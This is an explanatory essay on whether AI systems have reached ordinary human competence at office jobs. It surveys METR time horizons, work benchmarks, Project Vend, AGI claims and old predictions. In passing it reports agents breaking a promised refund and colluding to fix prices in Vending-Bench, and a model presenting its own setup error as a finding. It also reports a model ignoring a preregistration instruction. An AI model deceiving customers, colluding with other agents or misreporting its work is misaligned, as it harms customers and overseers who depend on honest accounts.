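METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the human working time of the tasks that a model completes half the time. To find it, METR pays skilled people to do each task and times them. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results. In its simplest form the curve is

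chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*β*)

where *t* is the time a person takes, *h* is the model's horizon and *β* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose *h* is 16 hours and *β* is 1. The model would succeed at 94% of one-hour tasks, 80% of four-hour tasks, 50% of 16-hour tasks and 20% of 64-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would therefore be four hours.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a 16-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the task, though people often take it to mean that a model can work by itself for 16 hours. Agents usually finish several times faster than people. Success rates also vary among tasks of the same length, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another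 third and gave mixed results on the rest.

Most of METR's tasks are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a computer can mark them. The people it times have about five years' relevant experience but are new to the project. A two-hour task is therefore one that a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours, and someone who already knows the project may finish it much faster.

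The longest horizons are hard to measure because METR has few tasks long enough to test them. In January METR (2026) more than doubled the number of tasks that take people at least eight hours, but only to 31 out of 228. Its public list of results ends in May 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, whose 80% horizon was about four hours. When METR added that model, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Benjamin Todd of the careers charity 80,000 Hours later estimated by extrapolation that the strongest available models have a horizon of 30 to 40 hours.

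Even the measured horizons are uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated them to allow for errors in the human times. The speed of progress hardly changed, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 16-hour horizon might really be seven hours or 37. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that AI models have about as much trouble with two-minute tasks as with half-hour ones, so going from three minutes to 30 was much easier for them than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

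Data from real workplaces suggest much shorter horizons. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents completed research tasks at the company without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The rate also depended heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, for example, but only 35% of the time at launching them.

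In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates from such data that the 80% horizon is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Extrapolating METR's trend gives horizons 33 and 41 times as long. Part of the gap arises because horizons are measured in human working time, and staff who know a project do its tasks faster than METR's newcomers would, perhaps by as much as ten times. The rest is probably because the work is messier, with vague requests and results that no program can mark. Models already struggled with messy work in METR's original study, where none passed 30% on the messier half of the tasks, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, though those models are now very old.

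METR has started to test this kind of work directly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, updates METR's measurements with much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the time horizon was still growing exponentially, but METR's staff found none of the evaluations that AI models designed for them useful. They rated the designs of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Designing a good evaluation is harder than anything in Maya's job, so this failure is weaker evidence about ordinary work than the poor results with vague requests.

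People who use the models all day can form a much better impression of them. Latent Space, a newsletter for software developers, tried GPT-6 Astra on every practical task its writers could think of and called it one of a new class of "fully capable AI Engineers". But the writers chose the tasks and judged the results themselves, and OpenAI's figures show that people still do that part of an engineer's job.

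### Projects with the details scattered

Artificial Analysis designed AA-Briefcase so that finding information is part of the work. *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026) describes 91 tasks across four invented business projects, each lasting several weeks. Specialists from companies such as Google and McKinsey wrote them. The files include more than 3,500 emails and 25,000 chat messages, some of which contradict one another. A typical assignment is to produce a financial model or a board presentation, and some of its requirements appear only in the files.

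In June 2026 the best model, Claude Fable 5, met every criterion on 3% of the 91 tasks. No model met even half of the criteria on 31 of them. The strongest models passed about 55% of the checks that depended only on the instructions, but about 40% of those that required information from five or more files. Weaker models tended to miss files or hand in unusable work, while stronger ones more often overlooked a requirement. Models of every strength left analysis wrong or unfinished.

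Artificial Analysis has not published a score for people, and a consultant who met every criterion on every task would be exceptional. The 3% is also out of date, because in early December all of the top 15 entries on the *AA-Briefcase v1.1* leaderboard were models released after that figure was measured. The leaderboard's main score rates models against one another, so it doesn't show how many tasks they now complete perfectly. The benchmark also leaves out the months of commitments in a real job, because a model starts every task without its own earlier work.

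GDPx, a more recent benchmark that the research firm SemiAnalysis released on 2 November, is also hard. One task simulates the purchase of a snack company and gives the model about 2,000 files to search. The best model completed 12% of the work across eleven specialist fields, and nearly every model scored zero in finance and law.

Epoch AI gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own office, such as designing a graphic or drafting a short article (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the requirements Epoch has for its staff. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) add in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Epoch would have rejected the work on every task or sent it back for revision if an employee had handed it in.

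One mistake came when GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other AI models. It set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then presented the missing answers as an important finding about those models. Maya could make a similar mistake, but an experienced employee would probably wonder why a fifth of the results were blank. In November, Hong (2026) tested six newer models on Epoch's tasks in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and again none met the staff standard.

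The most realistic of these tests uses work that clients had already paid for. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, video production and game development. Half of the projects had taken the freelancer more than 11 hours. An AI agent received the client's brief and files, and human judges decided whether a reasonable client would accept its work in place of the freelancer's.

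In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, and GPT-5 on 1.7%. Poor quality was the most common reason for failure (45.6%), followed by incomplete or malformed work (35.7%). In April 2026 AI was still failing at more than 95% of the projects, according to MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026). The leading companies have since released several stronger models, so the failure rate is probably lower now.

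People had completed all of these projects, but no one person could have done them all, since few architects also animate films. A dull but functional human might well score below 2.5%. The index shows that AI could not replace freelancers in general, but it is much weaker evidence about whether AI could do Maya's job.

### Why the scores differ so much

| Test | What the model receives | What counts as success | Result |
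|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | A complete brief and files | Experts rate the work at least as good as a professional's | 83% (GPT-5.4, March 2026) |
| OSWorld 2.0 | A goal and a working computer | The right final result, with or without partial credit | 72.6% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |
| Epoch AI's own tasks | An assignment from the office | Share of staff requirements met | 65% (Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, October 2026) |
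| AutomationBench | A goal, a policy and several applications | The right data in every system | 53.9% (Gemini 4 Carbon, November 2026) |
| GDPx | An assignment and a simulated workplace | The work completed | 12% (best model, November 2026) |
| AA-Briefcase | An assignment and hundreds of files | Every criterion met | 3% (Fable 5, June 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | A client's brief and files | A client would accept the work | 2.5% (best agent, October 2025) |

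The models and dates differ, but much of the spread in results comes from how the work is scored. Suppose a report has to meet 20 requirements and a model has an independent 90% chance of meeting each one. With partial credit, it scores 90% on average. If only a perfect report counts, it succeeds about 12% of the time (0.9^20). If experts compare the same model's reports with those of a professional who also misses a few requirements, the model might win 60% of the time.

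The score an employer should care about depends on whether they will correct the report before using it. An employer who plans to check it anyway may save hours with a report that meets 18 of 20 requirements, but one who wants to send it straight to a client needs all 20, or at least needs to know which two are missing.

A job also involves sequences of tasks. If a month's accounts take twenty steps and a system gets each one right 98% of the time, it gets all twenty right only about 67% of the time. If it notices half of its mistakes and redoes those steps, that rises to about 81%, and if it notices nine in ten, to about 95%. These figures assume that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first, so they don't hold if the system gets the same step wrong every time, or if the mistake is a payment that has already left the bank.

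AI models' accuracy has improved faster than their reliability. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan describes measuring both in models from three leading companies over about two years. Accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability rose by only five to ten percentage points. The reliability measures included whether an agent gives the same result each time and whether it can tell from its own record if it succeeded.

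More recent models still have this problem. AA-AnalystAgent tests models with questions about real spreadsheets and reports, such as how much California's public health insurance spent on medical transport. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of them correctly on all five attempts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). A company's finance director would want a much higher figure before they stopped checking the answers.

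### Letting an agent run a shop

Running a small business requires nearly everything that separate tasks leave out, because an early mistake affects what happens weeks later. In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. In this experiment, called Project Vend, the model chose the stock, found suppliers, set prices and chatted with customers, while people from Andon Labs filled the shelves.

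The AI system lost money running the shop, whose worth fell from $1,000 to less than $800. It passed up an offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost about $15, and sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. Customers repeatedly talked it into discounts. It once told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie, and for a while it asked people to pay into an account that did not exist.

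The second phase, later that year, used newer Claude models with better tools, such as a customer database, and a procedure for checking costs before quoting a price. The shop mostly stopped losing money. But staff could still talk the model into strange deals, including a plan to buy onions at a price fixed months ahead. The model was ready to agree until somebody pointed out that American law has banned trading in onion futures since 1958.

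Andon Labs also runs Vending-Bench, a simulation in which an agent manages a vending machine. In the first version, published in February 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with about $2,200 on average, while the one human volunteer ended with $844. But the model's results varied widely between runs. In some, it misjudged when a delivery would arrive and never recovered. One run ended with the model trying to report the machine's $2 daily fee to the FBI as a crime.

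These collapses have become rarer. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 finished with about $8,000 on average in the second version, which simulates a year and starts the agent with $500. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could earn about $63,000. Some of the model's profit came from dishonesty, which an owner who looked only at the bank balance would miss. The model promised a customer a refund and then didn't pay it, and when several agents competed, it arranged with the others to keep prices high.

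Researchers have since built other simulations of this kind. *Work Agents* (2026) describes E-Commerce Bench, in which an agent runs an online shop and is scored on the shop's total assets at the end of the year. Simulated customers are probably easier to deal with than real ones, and simulated suppliers don't change their contact details as real ones sometimes do.

### Taste, judgement and unnoticed faults

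In November 2026 Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, tested Claude Fable 5.2 on a range of large assignments and described the results in his newsletter, One Useful Thing. In one, he asked it to launch a business that would earn him at least $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. The model considered 22 ideas and chose a service that tells equipment sales staff which parks and water projects local governments are planning. It read the public agendas of 201 cities and counties to write the first issues.

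Mollick would have been impressed if a team of his MBA students had produced this by the end of a term. But he stopped before any customer could pay, because he worried that the business would give people something poor for their money. Some of the systems the plan relied on did not exist yet. The model's estimate of the chance of success was 20% to 40%. Mollick thought he could make a real attempt at the business if he added a few hours of human work a week. He noted that he would also question a person who made such a promise.

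He also asked the model to recreate a famously demanding literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. It did months' worth of research, and Mollick found no major errors, but the first version was a dull course website with tests. When he asked for something beautiful, the model made a children's game about ringing bells. It also explained why a poem's rhythm or wording mattered without considering what Auden had written about it. The model fixed each problem in minutes, but only after Mollick pointed it out.

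A research paper the model wrote had a similar fault. It examined how the cost of registering a company affects the number of new companies, which Mollick thought was an important question, and used a clever design. But it ran to 182 pages because the model responded to every criticism by adding an analysis and never cut anything. Mollick had asked the model to preregister the study, which means publishing the plan before seeing any results. Instead, the model kept its plans inside the project and wrote some of them after it had earlier results.

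These are one enthusiastic user's impressions, without scores or a comparison group, but they are useful because Mollick left the assignments open, as a manager might. They also fit Epoch AI's results, where models did worst at picking up a style from examples and at judgement. Zvi makes much the same complaint about GPT-6.2 Astra in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. He found that it could solve extremely hard problems but was poor at working out what the user wanted.

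Few ordinary jobs require taste in poetry, but Maya uses the same kind of judgement when she decides that the manager wants one page of figures, not nine. If she gets it wrong, he only has to tell her once. Mollick's corrections improved that project, but a copy of the model starting the next project won't benefit from them unless somebody writes them down.

### Why haven't employers replaced more people?

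If AI could do ordinary office jobs at a fraction of the cost, employers would have good reason to replace people with it. So far they have mostly not done so. In February 2026 the National Bureau of Economic Research published a survey of almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of their firms used AI, but more than 80% reported that it had not affected employment or productivity over the previous three years. Executives expected it to reduce employment by only 0.7% over the next three. The models have improved greatly since that survey, but they were already scoring higher than people on many tests during the period it covered.

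Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, attribute much of the delay to adoption. In his 2026 lecture, Narayanan compared AI with electricity. Factory owners at first gained little from replacing their steam engines with electric ones. The large gains came about 40 years later, after they had rearranged their factories to use electric power wherever they needed it and had changed how they hired and trained workers. He expects offices to need a similar reorganisation, which has hardly begun.

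He also argues that AI speeds up only part of a job. In software engineering, people decide what to build, write the code, and then deliver it, which includes testing, maintaining and taking responsibility for it. Writing the code was perhaps a third of the work. AI has made that part much faster, but the other two parts may be growing.

Employment figures may reveal little about competence. Machine translation came close to human quality nearly a decade ago, in Narayanan's judgement, yet the number of human translators has stayed roughly the same. One reason is that people translate more when translation is cheaper. So stable employment among bookkeepers would not prove that AI is bad at bookkeeping. Another possible explanation is that translation software matched people on sentences but not on the whole job, which includes asking a client what an ambiguous contract means and taking responsibility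 for the answer.

Critics reply that a truly capable AI could work in offices as they are. Dwarkesh Patel argued in December 2025 that people use slow adoption as an excuse for AI's missing abilities. He said companies already know how to take on new people, and an AI worker should be easier to take on, since it could read all of a company's messages and documents within minutes. Employers in the United States hire about five million people a month despite the risk that a new employee will do badly, and a firm could reduce that risk by copying an AI worker that had already proved itself elsewhere.

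Patel's argument is strong against the claim that AI can do a whole job. The electric motor could not replace a factory worker, so owners had to redesign the work to benefit from it. A system that could find out what "the usual figures" are, ring the supplier and remember June would fit into the shop as Maya did, with no redesign. Privacy rules, contracts and doubts about who pays for a mistake would still cause some delay, more in a cautious hospital than in a small shop. But if models could do ordinary office jobs unaided, at least some of those jobs would probably have disappeared almost entirely after several years of enormous spending on AI.

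Narayanan's own evidence also points partly to missing competence. He measured reliability because it is the concern people mention most when explaining why they don't use AI more, and he found that it had improved slowly. Staff who check everything an AI system produces may be responding sensibly to how often it is wrong.

Hong and colleagues had planned to include a basic chart-making task in their test, but they dropped it because Fable 5.1 could produce an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time. Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its daily work, though it still employs people to make the other charts. Fable 5.1 had come out only the month before, but Epoch AI is a small organisation that studies AI, so it was likely to adopt the model quickly.

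## Has any system already reached ordinary human competence?

An AI system that needs checking at work might still be as intelligent as the person who checks it. In a February 2026 commentary in *Nature*, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California San Diego argued that the best language models already had human-level general intelligence. Those models are now far behind GPT-6 Astra, so the argument should be easier to make today.

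### The case that it has

The San Diego group start from a common informal definition, on which a system has general intelligence if it can do almost all the mental tasks that a human can do. Erika Johnson summarised their reasoning for the university, and Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, on a news site for philosophers, quotes parts of the original. The argument runs roughly like this:

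1. Individual people have general intelligence.
2. No person can do everything, and everyone makes mistakes. A system can therefore have general intelligence despite errors and gaps.
3. Human beings are only one example of an intelligent thing. A machine does not need a body, goals of its own or a human way of learning.
4. What it does need is breadth, which means ability in many fields such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, which means doing well in them.
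5. People judge one another's intelligence from conversation and behaviour, without looking inside anyone's head. They should judge machines in the same way.
6. On that evidence, current models have enough breadth and depth.

For the last step, the group sort the evidence into tiers. The lowest is passing for human in conversation. In March 2025 other researchers at the university found that people judged GPT-4.5 to be the human 73% of the time, more often than they picked the real humans. The expert tier includes gold-medal results in academic olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent practical reasoning. The group think models have reached both tiers. They do not require the top tier, revolutionary discoveries, because hardly any people make them.

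Most of their replies to objections compare models with people. Models make things up, but people also have false memories and assert them confidently. Models need far more examples than a child does, but a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took one. Stephen Hawking dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and he was no less intelligent for it. Models act only when someone prompts them, but so did the Oracle of Delphi. These are good replies to the question of whether a model is intelligent, but weaker ones to the question of whether it could hold down a job, because an employer cares a great deal whether a new assistant takes one week or ten years to learn the routine.

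Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford already made this claim in 2023, in Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*. They expected people to look back on the models of that time as the first AGI, much as people now regard ENIAC, built in 1945, as the first general-purpose electronic computer. ENIAC was slow and unreliable, but its operators could program it for almost any calculation. "General" in this sense means able to attempt nearly anything. Dana also has to do things adequately, so a system could meet that definition and still be no use in a stockroom.

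### What Brockman and Huang claimed

In September two executives said that AGI had arrived or nearly had. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said at the launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September that people might one day look back on it as the model that was AGI, Live Science reported. In an interview about the model he said, "For me personally, I do think we're there."

OpenAI's launch materials did not formally claim that Astra is AGI, as Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* points out. OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that do better than people at most economically valuable work. Astra failed more than half of the office workflows in AutomationBench, so it is hard to see how it could meet that definition.

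Three days after the launch, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived" and credited Astra. The same day, OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). The AGI Society, an association of researchers in the field, noted that neither Brockman nor Huang had named a definition, a test or a threshold. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, asked whether Huang had a financial incentive. He obviously does, and although that doesn't make him wrong, his word counts for little without reasons.

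Huang made a similar claim in March on Lex Fridman's podcast, where he accepted a test. Fridman asked when AI could start a technology business and grow it to a value of $1 billion. Huang thought it already could, and added that the business would not have to stay that valuable, according to Fortune (2026). The test has very little to do with ordinary competence. Almost no human founder passes it, and a system could pass once by luck and still fail at routine work such as keeping track of invoices.

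### The case that it has not

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus reply to the San Diego group in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They object mainly to the fifth and sixth steps. Two systems can behave alike for different reasons, so success at a set of tasks does not show how a system will perform when conditions change. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without, including photographs they had never seen, but nobody concluded that the pigeons could reason about people.

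Their most useful evidence about language models is a 2025 comparison in which people and models rated the reliability of news sources under the same conditions. The final ratings often agreed. But when the evidence was thin or mixed, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models gave confident ratings even when the uncertainty was stated in the material. In an ordinary job, this difference may matter more than the ratings. For example, Dana rang someone about the leak because she knew she didn't know where the water shut off.

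Other parts of the reply are now out of date. Quattrociocchi and colleagues discount AI's mathematical results as fast recombination of known techniques, partly on problems that had stayed open because few people had tried them. That fairly describes some early results, but it doesn't fit a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Their economic estimates mostly date from 2023 to 2025. Their claim that models depend on people to set the task, judge the result and correct it holds up better. Even the two Erdős problems that Astra solved without guidance came with a precise statement and an automatic checker.

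The philosopher Tim Maudlin, in a comment on the Daily Nous article, objects to the same steps on different grounds. He imagines a gigantic table that lists a sensible reply to every possible typed conversation. It would behave intelligently, though nobody would call it intelligent. He also draws a comparison with shopping, where a glance is normally enough to recognise fruit, but not if the shopper knows that people have been working hard to make convincing imitations.

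A shop would happily employ Maudlin's table if it had the right answer to everything. But a manager can test only a sample of a candidate's answers, and has to guess the rest from what he knows about the candidate's background.

Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, said on the day of the launch that the model looked like a genuine advance. He was delighted that it wrote down the rules of the ARC-AGI-3 games as symbols, an approach he had advocated for nearly a decade. He thought the key question was how robust this ability was. He expected the model to do best where a computer can check the answer and to have plenty of trouble with open-ended real-world tasks. He called these impressions very tentative, but Epoch AI later found much the same pattern on office tasks.

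Marcus was harsher with Huang. According to Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026), he wrote that declaring AGI without defining it confuses the debate, and that Astra still falls short of the usual definitions.

### Ten tasks and a bet

Marcus does have a test of his own. In December 2024 Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, agreed on ten tasks and bet on them. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, was the optimist. If AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If not, Brundage gives $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses. They excluded physical tasks, and sorted the rest by the kind of person who could do them:

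| Who could do it | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film, laugh in the right places and explain the plot. Do much the same for a new novel. Write short biographies and obituaries without invented facts. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours. |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description. |
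| The most proficient people | Write books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize. Write screenplays worthy of an Oscar. Make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize. Turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check. |

On 3 September 2026 Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had yet succeeded at any of the ten tasks in the bet. He is one of the two people with money on the result, and the judges had not ruled. AI systems seem closer to succeeding at some of the tasks than at others. Live Science reported that Astra needed only about half as many moves per level as people in the ARC-AGI-3 games, but those are small puzzles on a grid, and the bet covers almost any video game. Claude produced a checkable proof of 17 million lines with Alpöge, but the bet requires success on 20 papers out of 20, from different areas of mathematics.

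Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts, because he helped develop the definition based on a well-educated adult and then answered Huang with a list on which several tasks look more like superintelligence. The accusation has some merit. Roytburg presents the list as things that a well-educated adult can do, but it includes writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay, which most well-educated adults plainly cannot do.

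The scoring rule is a bigger problem for judging ordinary competence. A system that could do everything in the first two rows would complete six tasks and lose the bet. A system that could write prize-winning books, make great discoveries and do everything else on the list except follow a film and learn a video game would complete eight and win. Marcus and Brundage regard eight as strong evidence that a system is general, and it would be, but the result can't show whether the system has reached Dana's level.

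The four ordinary tasks alone would make a better test if a later amendment did not require the obituaries to match those in the *New York Times*. Even then, the conditions would be lenient. The bet allows about $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work to prepare a system for each task, whereas Dana had five minutes with the label printer.

### Older tests

On 10 September, the AGI Society compared Astra against a much longer list of proposed tests. It began by acknowledging that AGI has no generally accepted test. According to Information Age, the AI researcher Toby Walsh thinks there may never be one, because the G stands for "general".

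For the Turing test, the society relied on evidence from earlier GPT models rather than Astra. That seems reasonable, since GPT-4.5 had already passed for human and there is little reason to think a later model would do worse if its developer wanted it to pass. The society also used earlier evidence for the Lovelace Test, which asks whether a system can create something its designers can't explain. Large neural networks make that test too easy. Bergen says the makers of language models do not understand why the models succeeded, so a designer would struggle to explain even an ordinary limerick.

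Astra also scored 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a set of realistic office tasks. The society concluded that the evidence covers several of the proposed dimensions of general intelligence, but nobody had evaluated Astra on others.

Physical tests are the clearest gap. Wozniak's coffee test needs a body, and so does the Piaget-MacGyver Room, in which testers set problems using whatever everyday objects are in a room. Astra has tidied a kitchen through a humanoid robot, but only as a demonstration. Nilsson's employment test covers whole jobs, while the work benchmarks measure tasks. Neither the coffee test nor the employment test has been run yet.

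The society also warned against pooling results from different systems. In September OpenAI proposed a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. An internal model stronger than Astra produced it, and OpenAI used Astra to convert the proposed proof into a form that a computer could check. The stronger model's work is therefore not evidence of what Astra can do. Similarly, Waymo's cars drive better than most people and Figure's robots fold towels, but no single system does both.

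### Which tasks count?

The two sides agree on most of the facts, including that Astra does very well on many tests and that people still have to check its work.

Part of the dispute is over what belongs on the list. Daniel Story, another commenter on Daily Nous, noticed that the San Diego group define general intelligence by the tasks humans can do, but then call it human-centred bias to include tasks that need a body. If the definition starts from what humans do, it is hard to object to a task for being human. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) makes the related complaint that the group slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI" as if the two were the same.

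*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) shows how much the answer depends on the definition used. It tests one claim, that current systems are AGI because they beat a well-educated adult at many mental tasks, against several families of definition, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The claim held up only under definitions based on task performance. It failed under those based on levels of capability, a full profile of mental abilities or how efficiently a system learns. There wasn't enough evidence to judge it under definitions based on economic work. One person did all the scoring, and Astra's success at unfamiliar games might now change the result for learning.

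AI passed the ordinary adult some time ago at conversation, reading, exams and short puzzles, but no system is close to handling everything in Dana's day. The answer isn't obvious for an office job done from home, like Maya's bookkeeping, and the other disagreements all bear on that case.

### How much help is allowed?

Agüera y Arcas told Musser that models can now call on other programs to cover their weak spots. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a search tool can hide a model's failure to recall what it has learned and its lack of any lasting memory of its dealings with a user, according to ZDNet Korea's *GPT-5는 기억상실증 걸린 천재… MIT·스탠퍼드의 AGI진단, 근거는?*. These hidden weaknesses matter when measuring a model's own cognitive abilities, but the standard of the dull but functional human allows a system to compensate for them. By that standard, several AI systems together could count as one bookkeeper,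 provided that software passes the work between them without a person's help.

In September the economist Basil Halperin asked GPT-5.6 to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify. It succeeded, but he told Roytburg that he had to babysit it for three hours. This was a single errand, and the model was older than Astra, but it illustrates how a system can complete a task and still need too much supervision for an employer to delegate it.

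The San Diego group don't think a system needs to act without being asked, and they give the Oracle of Delphi, which only answered questions, as an example. An oracle could not do Dana's job, because nobody would have thought to ask it about the damp cardboard. Software could partly solve this by prompting a model every ten minutes to look for anything wrong. The model would still have to pick out the damp cardboard from everything else in the room, without reporting thirty harmless things a day.

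Current systems probably fall short of Maya if they can use software but not constant human help. In tests where they have to find things out for themselves, they make too many errors for anyone to stop checking their work.

### Does one gap decide it?

The second step of the *Nature* argument is that gaps don't matter because every person has some. Everyone does have gaps, but mostly in abilities that other people specialise in. Dana can't draft a contract and a lawyer may be unable to fix a tap, yet both can remember on Thursday what someone told them on Monday. Models do well in the specialities and are weak at things that nearly everybody can do.

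In another comment on the article, David Duffy accepts this but still sides with the San Diego group. He compares language models to patients with neurological conditions, some of whom can't recall earlier conversations, and doubts that such a deficit means a person lacks general intelligence. Henry Molaison, one such patient, presumably couldn't have kept a shop's accounts by himself, but it would be strange to say that he had no general intelligence.

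Hendrycks and colleagues take the opposite view, comparing intelligence to an engine whose weakest part limits its power. The comparison fits jobs better than minds. A bookkeeper who forgets every agreement made before this morning can't do the work, however good their arithmetic, unless notes make up for the forgetting. An occasional mistake in counting coffee mugs wouldn't matter. So whether a model can do Maya's job could depend on how well it learns and remembers over months. Models do quite well with notes in a game that lasts a few minutes, but there is much less evidence for longer tasks.

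### Who has to prove what?

The San Diego group say that people credit one another with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than already exists for models. They take this as a reason to accept that models have it too, which leaves sceptics with the burden of finding failures. Marcus puts the burden on those making the claim, who would have to show that the ability holds up across open-ended work.

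Weak evidence is enough to judge people's competence because someone who demonstrates some abilities usually has the others too. This isn't true of models, so the burden of proof is on whoever claims that a model could replace Maya. But there has to be a limit to how much proof we demand. Dana never showed that she could handle every possible mishap, and a critic can postpone the verdict forever by thinking of new tasks.

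Even if the burden of proof lay with the critics, they could point to the models' failures on AutomationBench and Epoch AI's office tasks. This evidence is weakened by the lack of a comparison with ordinary staff. Epoch AI applies the standards of a research organisation, and a typical new clerk given the same files and an afternoon might also have had work sent back.

A fairer trial would give a current model and a newly hired bookkeeper the same kind of remote job for three months, with the same manager and the same access to files. It would count how often somebody had to step in and record the cost of every mistake that reached a customer. Project Vend came fairly close to this with a shop, but it had no human shopkeeper for comparison and used models that are now at least a year old. The bookkeeping trial would not cost much by the standards of the companies involved. If somebody had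 to step in no more often for the model than for the bookkeeper, that would be much better evidence of ordinary competence than any score Brockman or Huang could have cited.

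## How have practitioners judged the distance, and how have their judgements fared?

Until somebody runs a trial like that, estimates of how far AI is from ordinary human competence rest on judgement. AI researchers have made such estimates since the field began, and some are now old enough to check.

### Two old predictions

In August 2019 Ernest Davis, the computer scientist who warned against giving human tests to AI, said he would be surprised if AI reached human levels across the board within 50 years. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Ernie Davis* (2019) records his reasons: computers had no basic common sense, and researchers had no good theory of learning and did not know how to represent the meaning of a sentence or a scene. Davis thought the field would have to turn away from deep learning, which trains large neural networks on examples, before it could solve these problems, and he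 expected the work to take decades even then.

Davis had written a paper on science questions that are easy for people and hard for computers, and he also said a system that could answer every question in such a collection would impress him. So would a program that could read a simple story, or watch a film, and answer questions about it.

Most of this now exists. One of Davis's questions asks when a cow that died yesterday will probably be alive again, and any leading model should answer it correctly. Even on Humanity's First Exam, which its designers built from questions that models had got wrong, the best models are nearly always right on a single try. Language models have answered questions about stories for years. In February 2024 Google showed its Gemini 1.5 Pro model answering questions about a 44-minute silent film by Buster Keaton. Google chose the questions, but Davis asked only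 that a system answer questions, which is a lower standard than the one in the bet between Marcus and Brundage.

Deep learning systems could do most of the tasks Davis named within about five years. His date may still be right, since 2069 is a long way off and no system has the full range of human abilities. But he wrongly assumed that these tasks required general understanding and would therefore come late.

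Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped to create deep learning, made the opposite mistake. In 2016 he told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. Programs became very good at finding particular conditions on a scan, and by 2025 American regulators had cleared hundreds of them. But that year American hospitals were short of radiologists, and training programmes offered a record number of places.

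Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly. He said he had meant only image analysis, and thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He was roughly right about image analysis, but he had treated it as a radiologist's whole job. A study of Vancouver hospitals had found that radiologists spent only a little over a third of their time interpreting images. They also advise other doctors, decide which scan a patient needs and supervise procedures.

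### What surveys of researchers found

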